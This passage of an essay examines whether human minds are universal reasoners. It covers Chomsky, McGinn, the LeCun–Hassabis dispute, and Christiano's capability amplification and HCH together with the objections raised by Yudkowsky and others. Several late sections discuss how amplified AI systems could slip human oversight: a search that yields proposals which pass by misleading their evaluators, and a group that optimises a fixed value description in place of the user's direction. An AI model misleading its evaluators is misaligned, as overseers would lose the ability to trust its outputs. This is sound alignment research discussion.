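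Bostrom then compared what the three forms of superintelligence could achieve. An agent's direct reach is the set of tasks it can solve by itself. Its indirect reach also includes tasks it can get solved by creating other agents. If agent A can create agent B, then A's indirect reach contains all of B's, because A can create B and have B solve those tasks. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two, so all three would have the same indirect reach. Humans also have this indirect reach if they can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

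This is a claim about R, whereas the universality hypothesis is about D. Bostrom did not think the direct reaches were equal. He suggested that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two forms. Part of his reason was that human abilities don't come from brain size alone. Elephants have larger brains than ours but lack our specialised circuits for things like language. There may be other useful circuits that no animal has evolved. If so, a human mind that ran a million times faster would still lack them.

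Equal indirect reach is also little comfort to an overseer, who has to judge what a machine produces and not merely obtain it.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1970s that human minds must have limits of this kind. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he divided open questions into *problems*, which people may be able to solve, and *mysteries*, which lie outside what human minds can understand. His argument starts with children, who learn a language from a few years of patchy examples, far too few to pick out its grammar from all the grammars that would fit. Chomsky concludes that children are born with strong expectations about what a language can be like. These expectations make human languages easy to learn, but would make a very different kind of language hard or impossible to learn.

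Chomsky thinks science depends on a similar natural ability. The evidence never singles out one theory, yet scientists often find a good one after trying only a few. In his view, they can do this because certain kinds of theory come naturally to human beings, and it would be a lucky accident if those included all the true ones. He compares us with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but can't learn one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork. More time wouldn't help the rat, because it has no concept of a prime number and no way to acquire one.

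The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. McGinn believed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. But he argued that people can look for this property only by introspection, which tells them nothing about their neurons, or by studying the brain, where they never observe an experience. He also argued that reasoning from observations of the brain can only give scientists more physical concepts. He concluded that human minds are closed to the property, although another sort of mind might find it simple.

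Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that comparisons with animals don't support this conclusion. A monkey that can't understand electrons isn't puzzled by them, because it can't understand the question either. People do understand the question of how brains produce experience, at least well enough to argue about it. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it, and Dennett's objection doesn't cover questions that people can't even ask. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, gave this inability as the reason people feel that their minds are general. "We can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", he said in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

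Chomsky's argument resembles the theory of search. Levin search takes a very long time to reach a program with a tiny share of the running time, but it does reach it. If people's preferences among ideas work the same way, they only cause delay, and a universal agent is allowed any finite delay. Only ideas with a share of exactly zero would stay permanently out of reach. Chomsky's argument from children shows that people have strong preferences among ideas. To show that there are mysteries, he would also need to show that slow, deliberate effort can't overcome these preferences.

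The history of physics suggests that people can overcome at least some limits of their intuition. Nobody finds it natural that time passes more slowly for a moving clock, or that a particle can lack a definite position, but physicists learned to handle both ideas with the help of mathematics. Chomsky interprets this history differently. Newton's contemporaries wanted a mechanical explanation of gravity, in which things push and pull on each other by contact. Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but he never found a mechanism. Later scientists stopped looking for one and settled for a theory they could understand, even though the world it described made no mechanical sense to them. Physics is evidence for human universality if understanding means having a theory one can use and explain, but if it requires the kind of explanation Newton's contemporaries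 wanted, people may have run into a problem beyond their understanding 300 years ago and set it aside.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that some other mind could understand something we couldn't, even with such help, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to a belief in the supernatural. According to the show notes for the podcast *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he thinks there is "no categorical difference" between people and any alien or superintelligent AI.

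Deutsch's reply skips a step. Rees could accept that everything has an explanation and that some mind could grasp it, and still doubt that human minds can. Quantum theory explains how atoms behave, even though no chimpanzee will ever understand it. To rule out a similar limit for humans, Deutsch has to assume premise 3 again, that people could run another mind's explanation as a program and come to understand it by studying how it works.

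The gap between chimpanzees and people has two interpretations. One is that some ancestor of ours crossed the universality threshold after the two lineages separated, perhaps when language became able to express an unlimited number of thoughts, and that there is no further threshold. The other is that people are one level above chimpanzees, with more levels above us.

Biology fits the second view at least as well as the first. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six million years ago, a short time for evolution, and a human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, arranged in much the same way. Some people add that our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were able to, so we are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could build one. This is a good reason to expect that much greater intelligence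 is possible. But it doesn't settle whether greater intelligence would bring new kinds of understanding or just the same kinds much sooner, because a species could be barely intelligent enough to build a civilisation and still be universal.

The defenders' best evidence is that a patient teacher can show an ordinary teenager how to work through the table of rules for a universal Turing machine, which no chimpanzee can learn to do. Trainers have taught chimpanzees over a hundred signs and the order of the numerals from one to nine, but nothing comparable. Small improvements in a brain can therefore add up to a difference in kind, and humans have crossed at least one such threshold. The ability they gained, described in premise 2, makes them computationally universal, apart from their mistakes and limited supply of paper. Even a more capable agent can't compute anything that humans can't compute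 in principle. If premise 3 is true, that was the last threshold that mattered. Otherwise there could be more, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't indicate how many.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that two leading AI researchers had much the same argument in public in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, because the term is supposed to describe human intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion", he said. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

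Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but he argued that the design of a general system allows it, in principle, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximately Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

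LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis to mean by "general intelligence" the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say people have neither. They also doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but say it wouldn't matter much if it were. In their view, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

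The share of possible problems that human minds can solve is certainly tiny. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^1024 possible rules for answering it, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers, with no description much shorter than the list itself. They contain nothing for any mind to understand, and every finite machine faces the same limit. This part of the argument counts against the claim that human minds can solve all possible problems, but it has little force against the claim that they can solve all relevant ones.

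Chess is a better example because computers do play it better than people. Goldfeder and colleagues write that Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time but is good only by human standards, and that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Hassabis's answer depends on unlimited time. Suppose a chess program performs ten billion simple steps in a second. If Carlsen worked through the same program by hand at one step a second, he would need about 317 years to reproduce one second of its computation, and he would then make the same move. He can therefore play as well as the computer on the loose reading of "enough time" but comes nowhere close on the stricter one, and LeCun and Hassabis could agree on all of this.

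They would still disagree about whether such a person has learned anything. Hassabis wrote that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that it can compute anything computable. The comparison with a Turing machine supports only the weaker claim, because a Turing machine runs the program it is given and learns nothing unless the program makes it learn. The invention of chess is better evidence for Hassabis's claim, since evolution can't have prepared anyone for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues admire people's ability to adapt and specialise, but they think it works only within the range of tasks that humans evolved to deal with. That range would have to be very wide to include quantum theory and the design of the Boeing 747, and they don't say where it ends.

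## Building a stronger reasoner from many limited ones

People debating the limits of human minds have not agreed on a test for whether a mind is permanently stuck. In his essay *Capability amplification* (2016, reposted 2019), Paul Christiano proposed such a test for groups of limited reasoners. He starts with a weak agent and a way of combining copies of it into a stronger one, and asks which kinds of behaviour repeating this process can produce.

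It is very hard to write down what a powerful AI system should do. A system that imitates people will be no more capable than they are, and one that does whatever looks good to them will inherit their errors of judgement. Christiano therefore wanted to define a step that makes an agent somewhat better, without first defining what a perfect agent would do.

### Amplifying a policy

A *policy* is a rule that gives an output for every input. If A is a policy for answering questions, its amplified version, A⁺, gives whatever answer people reach in a fixed amount of time when they can ask A questions, think for themselves, and use any other tools they have.

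Christiano gives an example with a limit of twenty seconds. Someone asks A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A answers "I don't know". The person then asks how to quantify solubility, and A says to measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. With two more questions, the person learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, then compares the figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. A could supply all the facts but couldn't combine them, so A⁺ answers a question that A can't.

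This improvement takes time. For the general problem, Christiano supposes that A runs in one second and that people have a day, 86,400 times as long, to produce the output of A⁺. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the extra time matters more than having a weaker policy to start from. If people could efficiently improve any weak policy, they could start with a neural network with random settings and keep improving it.

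The weakest starting point is the policy ∅, which never does anything, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can do in a day with no help from A.

### Reachability and obstructions

Saying that one policy improves on another requires a way to compare them. Christiano writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation they think might arise in practice. This leaves some pairs unranked. If one policy can use French but not German, and another can use German but not French, neither is at least as good as the other.

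A⁺ is too slow to be the starting point for another round, since each call to it would take a day. The next round needs a fast policy that captures some of what A⁺ can do. Christiano therefore considers a class 𝒜 of policies that people can run efficiently, such as all those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. A policy C is *reachable* from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜,

A = B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ = C,

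in which Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every step. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

This is the chain condition as Shah corrected it. Christiano's description required only that each policy be "no better than" the amplification of the one before. But the German speaker is no better than the French speaker, so a chain could pass from French to German even though no amplification had produced any German. Another reader, Hoagy, suggested comparing policies by their average performance, which would rank every pair. Hoagy admitted that this is a much weaker standard, and a policy with a good average could still fail terribly in a rare case.

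Chris_Leong raised a more serious problem, which is that a policy worse than A⁺ may turn out better once people amplify it, perhaps because it is more willing to ask for help. The definition allows for this, because a chain can go through any policy that A⁺ matches. But someone then has to find the right policy among a vast number of candidates, so a policy can be reachable without anyone knowing how to reach it.

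An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces anything at least as good as a policy in 𝓗. Christiano describes obstructions as dual to reachability, meaning that C is reachable from A exactly when no obstruction has A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗. If there is such an obstruction, a chain from A to C would have to cross from 𝓛 to 𝓗 at some step, which the obstruction rules out. Conversely, if C is not reachable from A, we can construct an obstruction by putting A and everything reachable from A into 𝓛, and everything else, including C, into 𝓗. This division is an obstruction because if people could amplify a policy in 𝓛 to match some policy D in 𝓗, then D would be reachable from A and would belong in 𝓛.

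Researchers can therefore look both for better ways to amplify a reasoner and for obstructions that no amplification of that kind can overcome. If amplification can solve every task that the obstructions don't rule out, they know exactly which tasks the method can solve. This result applies only to that method, because a better way of combining copies might overcome the same obstruction.

If policies have a numerical score, an obstruction may be described by a single number ℓ, such that no number of rounds of amplification can raise a policy that scores ℓ or less above ℓ. Shah noted that this is only meaningful if ℓ is below the highest score in 𝒜. If all obstructions have this form and ℓ is the highest such number, every agent above ℓ can reach all of 𝒜, and ℓ is the universality threshold for that class. There may be several such numbers, just as there may be several levels above human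 minds.

Christiano hoped that a convincing obstruction would show where it becomes hard to say what "good behaviour" means. A reader called rmoehn found this circular, because people need a standard of good behaviour to sort policies into 𝓛 and 𝓗. rmoehn suggested amplifying until nothing improves and defining 𝓗 as the policies not reached, much as in the proof above. That makes the division precise, but people would still have to judge whether A⁺ is as good as a policy they have never been able to produce.

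### The limit of repeated amplification

Let H be what one person does in a day, using any tools except A. Then ∅⁺ is a simple arrangement of copies of H. The next policy, ∅⁺⁺, combines H with ∅⁺, so it also consists of copies of H. The same is true after any number of rounds, although the number of copies grows exponentially. Christiano argues that under some simple mathematical assumptions the sequence converges to a policy Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged (Ω⁺ = Ω). Ω has a short definition, although no computer could calculate it.

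According to Christiano, anything that Ω can't do is unreachable. This follows if amplification preserves the ranking, so that A ⪰ B always implies A⁺ ⪰ B⁺. The first policy in a chain from ∅ is then no better than ∅⁺, the second is no better than ∅⁺⁺, and so on, so no policy in the chain is better than the limit, Ω. Leong objected that amplification might not preserve the ranking, in which case a chain that passes through weaker policies could reach one that can do things Ω can't.

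Ω is very similar to HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one human. Christiano had named HCH earlier in 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH* (reposted in 2018), where he imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

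A reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process could end. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tower of copies is infinite and none of them does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, answered that Hugh can avoid this by dividing up hard questions, as Rosa does. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it from three smaller results. He gives each one to a copy, who may split it again, until some copy can write out a proof directly. Copies on different branches don't communicate, so they may prove the same result thousands of times.

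Kennaway replied that each new question would then have to be smaller than the last in some well-ordered sense, and that Hugh would get only "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster". Someone who accepts the universality hypothesis could be content with that, because the hypothesis implies that unaided Hugh would eventually get every relevant answer.

If Hugh doesn't ask the machine smaller questions than the one he was given, HCH may not be uniquely defined. Suppose he always asks the machine the original question and repeats its reply. Then "yes" and "no" both fit the definition. The reader cousin_it worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that there can be many solutions, and said that people would have to work to rule out the bad ones.

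He also defined buildable versions, such as a program that predicts what a person would say after consulting the same program. These can't be more capable than the prediction method they use. An AI system trained to approximate HCH may therefore still get stuck, even if HCH itself has no obstructions.

### From hints to shared memory

How much Ω can do depends on how the copies are allowed to work together. Christiano built his method in stages. In the first, one copy of A reads the task and writes a hint for a second copy, the leader, which then acts. Together they have twice as long to think, and even a poor hint may be better than none. The second version lets the leader create any number of helpers, ask them questions and return to the same helper later. In the third, helpers can create helpers of their own.

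A person who can read only a short message still can't sort a list of a million names, or even pass it on. Christiano therefore lets messages contain *pointers*, which tell the recipient where to find a document or another agent. A helper can open a pointer to see a small part of the list, or pass the pointer on unopened. In the last version, the agents also share a large external memory and can run programs on it.

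*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that worked on such methods, describes how to divide a task among workers who have fifteen minutes each. To calculate 351 × 5,019, for example, a worker can ask others for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and add the answers to get 1,761,669. If the worker's fifteen minutes keep running while the others are busy, the entire tree of workers has to finish within fifteen minutes. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think while waiting. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the task to a new worker after each question, with notes on what has happened so far. Each worker also receives a limited number of further calls to share among the helpers, which keeps the tree finite.

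Ought wants a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. This is close to the universality hypothesis, but applied to an organisation of limited reasoners rather than a single mind.

Computer scientists can prove something like this guarantee for tasks that a program can carry out. Suppose that each person can reliably do any calculation of length polynomial in the length of the question, and that the copies' answers are always correct. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that HCH can then solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, even without pointers. To find out what a Turing machine is doing at step i, a person asks about its state at step i − 1 and the symbols near its reading head, then applies the table of rules. The copies who receive these questions ask about step i − 2,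 and so on back to the start. Nobody has to read the whole tape, and the questions stay short because even the number of step 2^100 has only 31 digits.

Still longer computations would have step numbers too long for anyone to read, but pointers remove this limit too. Each person can look at one square of the tape, carry out one step and pass on a pointer to the rest. This lets the tree solve any yes-or-no problem that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually.

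These proofs show that the tree is computationally universal, which is an easy standard to meet. Each person applies a rule without needing to know what the program is for, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Somebody must also have already found the program, or the tree must search for one. Christiano hoped people would cooperate by using their own judgement on each piece, and no similar theorem exists for that kind of cooperation.

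### An obstruction made of random bits

Christiano constructed one case in which he could prove that amplification gets stuck. Suppose his brain stores a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, as if by coin toss. The only way to learn a value is to dictate the string to him at one bit per second and wait for his answer. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

Nobody can dictate a string longer than N bits in N seconds. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that people could carry out if they knew f only for strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 combines the information in the policy with what Christiano can answer in N seconds, and neither depends on f for longer strings. The result is therefore also in 𝓛, however many times the amplification is repeated.

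With N = 3, people can learn the value of f for all 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three bits. But a separate coin toss determines the value for each of the 16 four-bit strings, so the 14 known values give no information about them. A group would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing all 16 correctly. More copies don't help, because each copy also has only three seconds. Notes don't help either, because a copy takes in one bit per second, so reading the first three bits from someone else's notes uses all its time.

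One more second would be enough to learn any of the 16 values. A single Christiano with unlimited time could evaluate f for a string of any length, so he is universal over this class of tasks, but a tree of short-lived Christianos is not.

No real brain could store such a function for long strings, since there are more than a billion billion strings of 60 bits. But people do have knowledge that they can use only after long immersion, such as a doctor's sense of a patient she has treated for years. If nobody could reconstruct that sense from notes within a day, copies of the doctor that each ran for only a day would lose it.

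Whether the obstruction matters depends on what f contains. If f contains only random bits, any other random bits would do. If it describes what Christiano values, the AI will know less about his values than he does. He thought this would be tolerable, because the AI could still understand that people want to avoid anything terrible and stay in control, and it could learn the rest later. A reader, Дмитрий Зеленский, objected that an AI with a crude idea of "terrible" could do catastrophic harm before anyone had time to correct it. Christiano worried most about the case where f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI without f might then lose out to one that has it.

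In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses how dividing up questions can lose a more ordinary ability, such as translation. Someone who has seen many English sentences with their French translations may be able to translate a new one but can't explain how, so the work can't be divided into steps for others to do. For safety, he wants to break questions up so finely that nobody reads anything complex enough to mislead them. No translator would then see a whole sentence, and translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and be "stuck with recommendations" to consult a dictionary.

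He was willing to accept this, as long as the group could still learn from dictionaries and experts. He was more concerned about whether a large enough group of people who each answer only simple questions could become arbitrarily smart, or would also get stuck. If it could, a giant table of human answers to those questions would be enough for any amount of reasoning. Such a table must exist if humans are universal at all, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime, but nobody knows whether a small one exists.

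### Ten levels of ten questions

These definitions give little sense of what a real tree might achieve. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine one with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. There is one person at the top, ten on the second level, a hundred on the third, and a billion on the tenth. The total is

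1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million person-years. If everyone sent out all ten questions at once, the work could be over in about ten days. Nine-tenths of the people would be on the bottom level, with a day to think and nobody to ask.

Even rare failures would happen often in a tree this large. Christiano writes in the essay on security amplification that once in a million days he might feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". At that rate, about 1,100 people in the tree would feel it on their one day of work. He expects that groups of copies could outvote a member who goes wrong by chance. But an argument that would mislead one copy would mislead all of them, so voting wouldn't help.

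Christiano replied that the hardest problem such a tree could solve would depend on the human, but he guessed that it was about as hard as "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. He had chosen a similar task, writing a relativity textbook, as a hard case for Ω. The exchange ends with cousin_it pointing out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asking him to describe a typical day for someone at each level of the tree.

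## How far understanding can be divided

Christiano made the relativity textbook example difficult on purpose. People who have never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and each person works for one day.

The group may not be able to take one member from no calculus to Einstein's equations in a day and have that person write the book, since students usually spend years on mathematics before they reach general relativity. If it can't, the group must write the book without any member understanding its subject.

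Some sentences would be easy to check. Suppose a draft says that a clock on a 1,000-metre mountain gains 3.4 microseconds a year on a clock at sea level. To a good approximation, the higher clock runs faster by the fraction gh/c², where g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), h is the height and c is the speed of light. That comes to 9.8 × 1,000 / (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1.09 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplying by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.16 × 10⁷, gives 3.4 microseconds. Someone who knows only arithmetic can confirm the figure in a few minutes.

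That person still doesn't know why gravity affects clocks, or whether a student who has reached page 40 is ready for the formula. The group can ask other members, but a good answer about page 40 depends on what the other chapters cover and what students tend to get wrong.

Christiano took some encouragement from mathematical proof, which connects a hard problem to a long sequence of simple steps. To check line 700 of a fully written-out proof, a person needs only the rule it applies and the few earlier lines it cites. He thought there might be more general methods of this kind. But a textbook writer has to explain a theory and decide what to leave out, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for that.

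### One day to learn algebra

Yudkowsky, who had answered Corbin in 2002, returned to the subject in an exchange with Christiano that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018. He warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal he was criticising. Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that a group of this kind couldn't get past, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation.

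Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks, which means adjusting a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Most training methods use only the slope of the error, which shows which small adjustments reduce it fastest. Hessian-free optimisation also uses information about how the slope changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers.

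Yudkowsky's workers are smart, but they start out knowing only arithmetic, and in the one day they have, they can get as far as understanding algebra. He picked Hessian-free optimisation because it has no everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people a rough idea of a second derivative, but he could think of no picture that would let an engineer without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. If there is one, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He also ruled out the easy solution of having the workers operate a Turing machine that runs an AI and letting the AI do the inventing.

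Parts of Hessian-free optimisation are simpler than the name suggests. If a network had one adjustable number w and its error were 3w², the slope would be 6w. At w + 0.1 the slope would be 6w + 0.6, a change of 0.6 over a distance of 0.1, or a rate of 6. The method can use the same subtraction with a million numbers, comparing the slopes at two nearby settings to see how the slope changes in one chosen direction. Someone who learned algebra that morning could probably check this. Yudkowsky's example is more convincing as a case of not knowing what to ask. To see why the subtraction is useful, a person has to know what the slopes are for, why ordinary training is slow, and why the full table is too large.

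Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. He wouldn't use this example, because developing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning, but he thought groups could manage tasks that seemed even harder to him. Before any experiment, he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail.

In a discussion with readers, Christiano also argued more generally that if people can write an idea down formally, a group can divide the formal version among its members, and intuition only helps a person reach the same conclusions sooner. This argument works well for the calculus in a modern textbook, but less well for the period when people were inventing calculus. Mathematicians used calculus successfully for more than a century before anyone could rigorously explain why it worked, so during that time they had no complete formal version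 to divide.

The limit is one day because Christiano's AI systems learn from examples of people's work, and Yudkowsky reports that there would be too few examples if each one took a person a month. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do "nice things". He was much less confident about people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day, and wasn't sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

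A reader compared the one-day workers to alchemists who spend most of their lives learning what earlier alchemists found out. Suppose each worker has L days and can absorb r pages of earlier findings a day. Once the findings fill K pages, a new worker needs K/r days to catch up and has L − K/r days left to add anything. Progress stops when K = rL. At 100 pages a day, one-day workers stop at 100 pages, whereas people with 10,000 days could reach a million. Better textbooks raise r, and workers who specialise don't have to read everything, so the real limit would be higher. But any problem that requires one person to know all the findings would still have a limit.

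The reader guessed that a week might be enough, including a day or two to catch up. Someone else doubted this, because in creative science and engineering a newcomer might need the whole week to absorb the current state of the work. Christiano asked for an example from modern science of an understanding that many short-lived people couldn't divide among themselves. He suggested they could define a theory as the only account of the world that satisfies conditions A and B, and make one person responsible for A and another for B.

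Einstein's search for general relativity partly fit this pattern. He wanted equations that agreed with Newton's when gravity was weak and that kept the same form in any coordinates. In 1912 he wrote equations close to the final ones but dropped them, apparently because he wrongly believed that they disagreed with Newton's. He came back to them three years later. A worker responsible only for checking agreement with Newton's equations could easily have made the same mistake, and the others would have had no reason to question it. A large group could have had many people check this independently, but if the mistake came from a shared assumption about gravity, most of them would have repeated it.

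### Good intentions in a large group

The MIRI exchange raises two separate worries. A group of limited people may be unable to do the task, and if the group succeeds, its members' good intentions may not influence what it does.

When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what such a group would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment, and reports that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

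Searle used the Chinese room to argue that the man's lack of understanding carries over to the whole system. Yudkowsky turned this around by supposing that the system understands Chinese although the man inside doesn't. If the conversation is about where to eat, the man can't get the restaurant he prefers, because he doesn't know that anyone is discussing restaurants. In the same way, good people who operate the parts of a Turing machine have no good influence on the program it runs. Letting them break the rules when they thought it right wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the program was doing good or harm.

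If the members need to understand the work, one day may be too short for them to do it, but if they can do it without understanding it, they may be running a program whose purpose they can't judge.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning members don't guarantee a well-behaved group, but he argued that bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best by some standard. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He said the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking.

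Christiano's essay on security amplification shows how easily a group could go wrong. One member asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Both questions sound innocent, but the group is now pursuing a fixed description, which may be wrong, instead of taking direction from the user. Christiano concluded that the members must be sensible and must also know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He regarded this as an unsolved theoretical problem.

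How people divide the work also matters. A pharmacist who sees only a prescription can stop a tenfold overdose without knowing the patient's illness, because the harm is visible in the prescription itself. A person told to write a 1 and move left can't stop any harm. Yudkowsky's argument is decisive against dividing work like a Turing machine, but weaker against dividing it like a hospital. Hospital staff, however, have years of training and a good idea of what the hospital is for.

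### A player that stops improving

Christiano modeled amplification on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In his account, a neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure explores where they lead. The search finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to predict the search's results improves it. The improved network then makes the next search better.

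Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo had outside help, because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a different Go program, a network that feeds its output back into itself and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. This network gets no outside signal of whether it is getting better or worse. Training a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, and continuing from there, saves time. But if the first network can't become arbitrarily good at Go however long it runs, the second can't either.

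Steady improvement does not prove that a process is universal. Suppose the network starts with a playing strength of 1,000 points, and each stage of training closes half the gap to 1,800. Its strength rises to 1,400, then 1,600, then 1,700, and keeps rising without ever reaching 1,800.

Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the agent at its core could become very smart in the limit. Christiano accepted this and agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected humans to "eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face".

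This is the universality hypothesis with a modest class of tasks, since Christiano's people need only find good enough answers to the questions we face. But he added that he meant even humans who have only a short time, which is a much stronger claim about the people. Someone could believe that one patient person would find good enough answers in a thousand years and still doubt that a million people with one day each would.

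People also differ from Yudkowsky's network in that they often find out when they are wrong. Bridges fall down, experiments fail, and a colleague can find a gap in a proof. For many questions in science and engineering, a group that can run experiments has something like AlphaGo's final score. It has much less feedback on which risks are worth taking or what people ought to value. Even if everyone agrees on an answer to such a question, that doesn't by itself show that the answer is good.

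### Flashes of insight

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus. He had been working on a new family of functions, and he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, but checked the result when he got home. He couldn't have divided this insight into smaller questions for colleagues to answer.

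Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers what this would mean for an AI trained to imitate a tree of people. One of his criteria is "performance competitiveness", meaning whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. If those jobs require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the system fails. It should pass if people can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. Hubinger adds that an untrained person doesn't have to be able to do this, as long as the people who supply the training examples can.

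Christiano answers that search can substitute for insight. A group can generate many proposals, perhaps by asking copies of a person for their best ideas, and evaluate each one carefully. If the right idea would occur to a person on one day in a million, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a million copies thinks of it in one day, and a 95 per cent chance with three million copies. Poincaré's story fits this, because he could slowly check an idea that had come to him in an instant.

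The difficulty moves to evaluating the proposals. If the evaluators wrongly approve one bad proposal in 100,000, three million proposals will produce about 30 bad ones that pass and only about three good ones. Generating more proposals doesn't change this ratio, so the group needs better evaluators. A second independent check would remove nearly all the bad proposals, unless they pass because of a mistake that all the evaluators make. A powerful search is good at finding such mistakes, and it may produce a proposal that passes because it misleads the evaluators. Christiano acknowledged this risk. He thought evaluation could take much more effort than the search, but left open whether a group of people who each see only a little could make it secure.

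A reader objected that brute-force search sacrifices speed. Christiano replied that the tree of people was never meant to be fast, because in practice a system trained to imitate it solves the tasks. The reader also thought that a more selective search would be safer, since it could avoid dangerous proposals. Christiano agreed that his method only replaces the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of securely recognising one. This helps with a mathematical proof, which people can check line by line, but recognising a good new theory of physics or a good plan for governing a country may take as much insight as finding it.

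### Skills that don't split

Christiano's example of translation came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety. A translator can't divide her skill among other people, because she can use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind.

In the French sentence *Les avocats étaient mûrs*, *avocats* can mean either lawyers or avocados, and *mûrs* can mean either mature or ripe. If a different person translates each word, the group may report that the lawyers were ripe. The group can easily prevent this mistake by having someone check which meanings go together. But a good translator also notices when a phrase is slightly old-fashioned or a compliment isn't quite sincere, and she may be unable to say which words gave her that impression.

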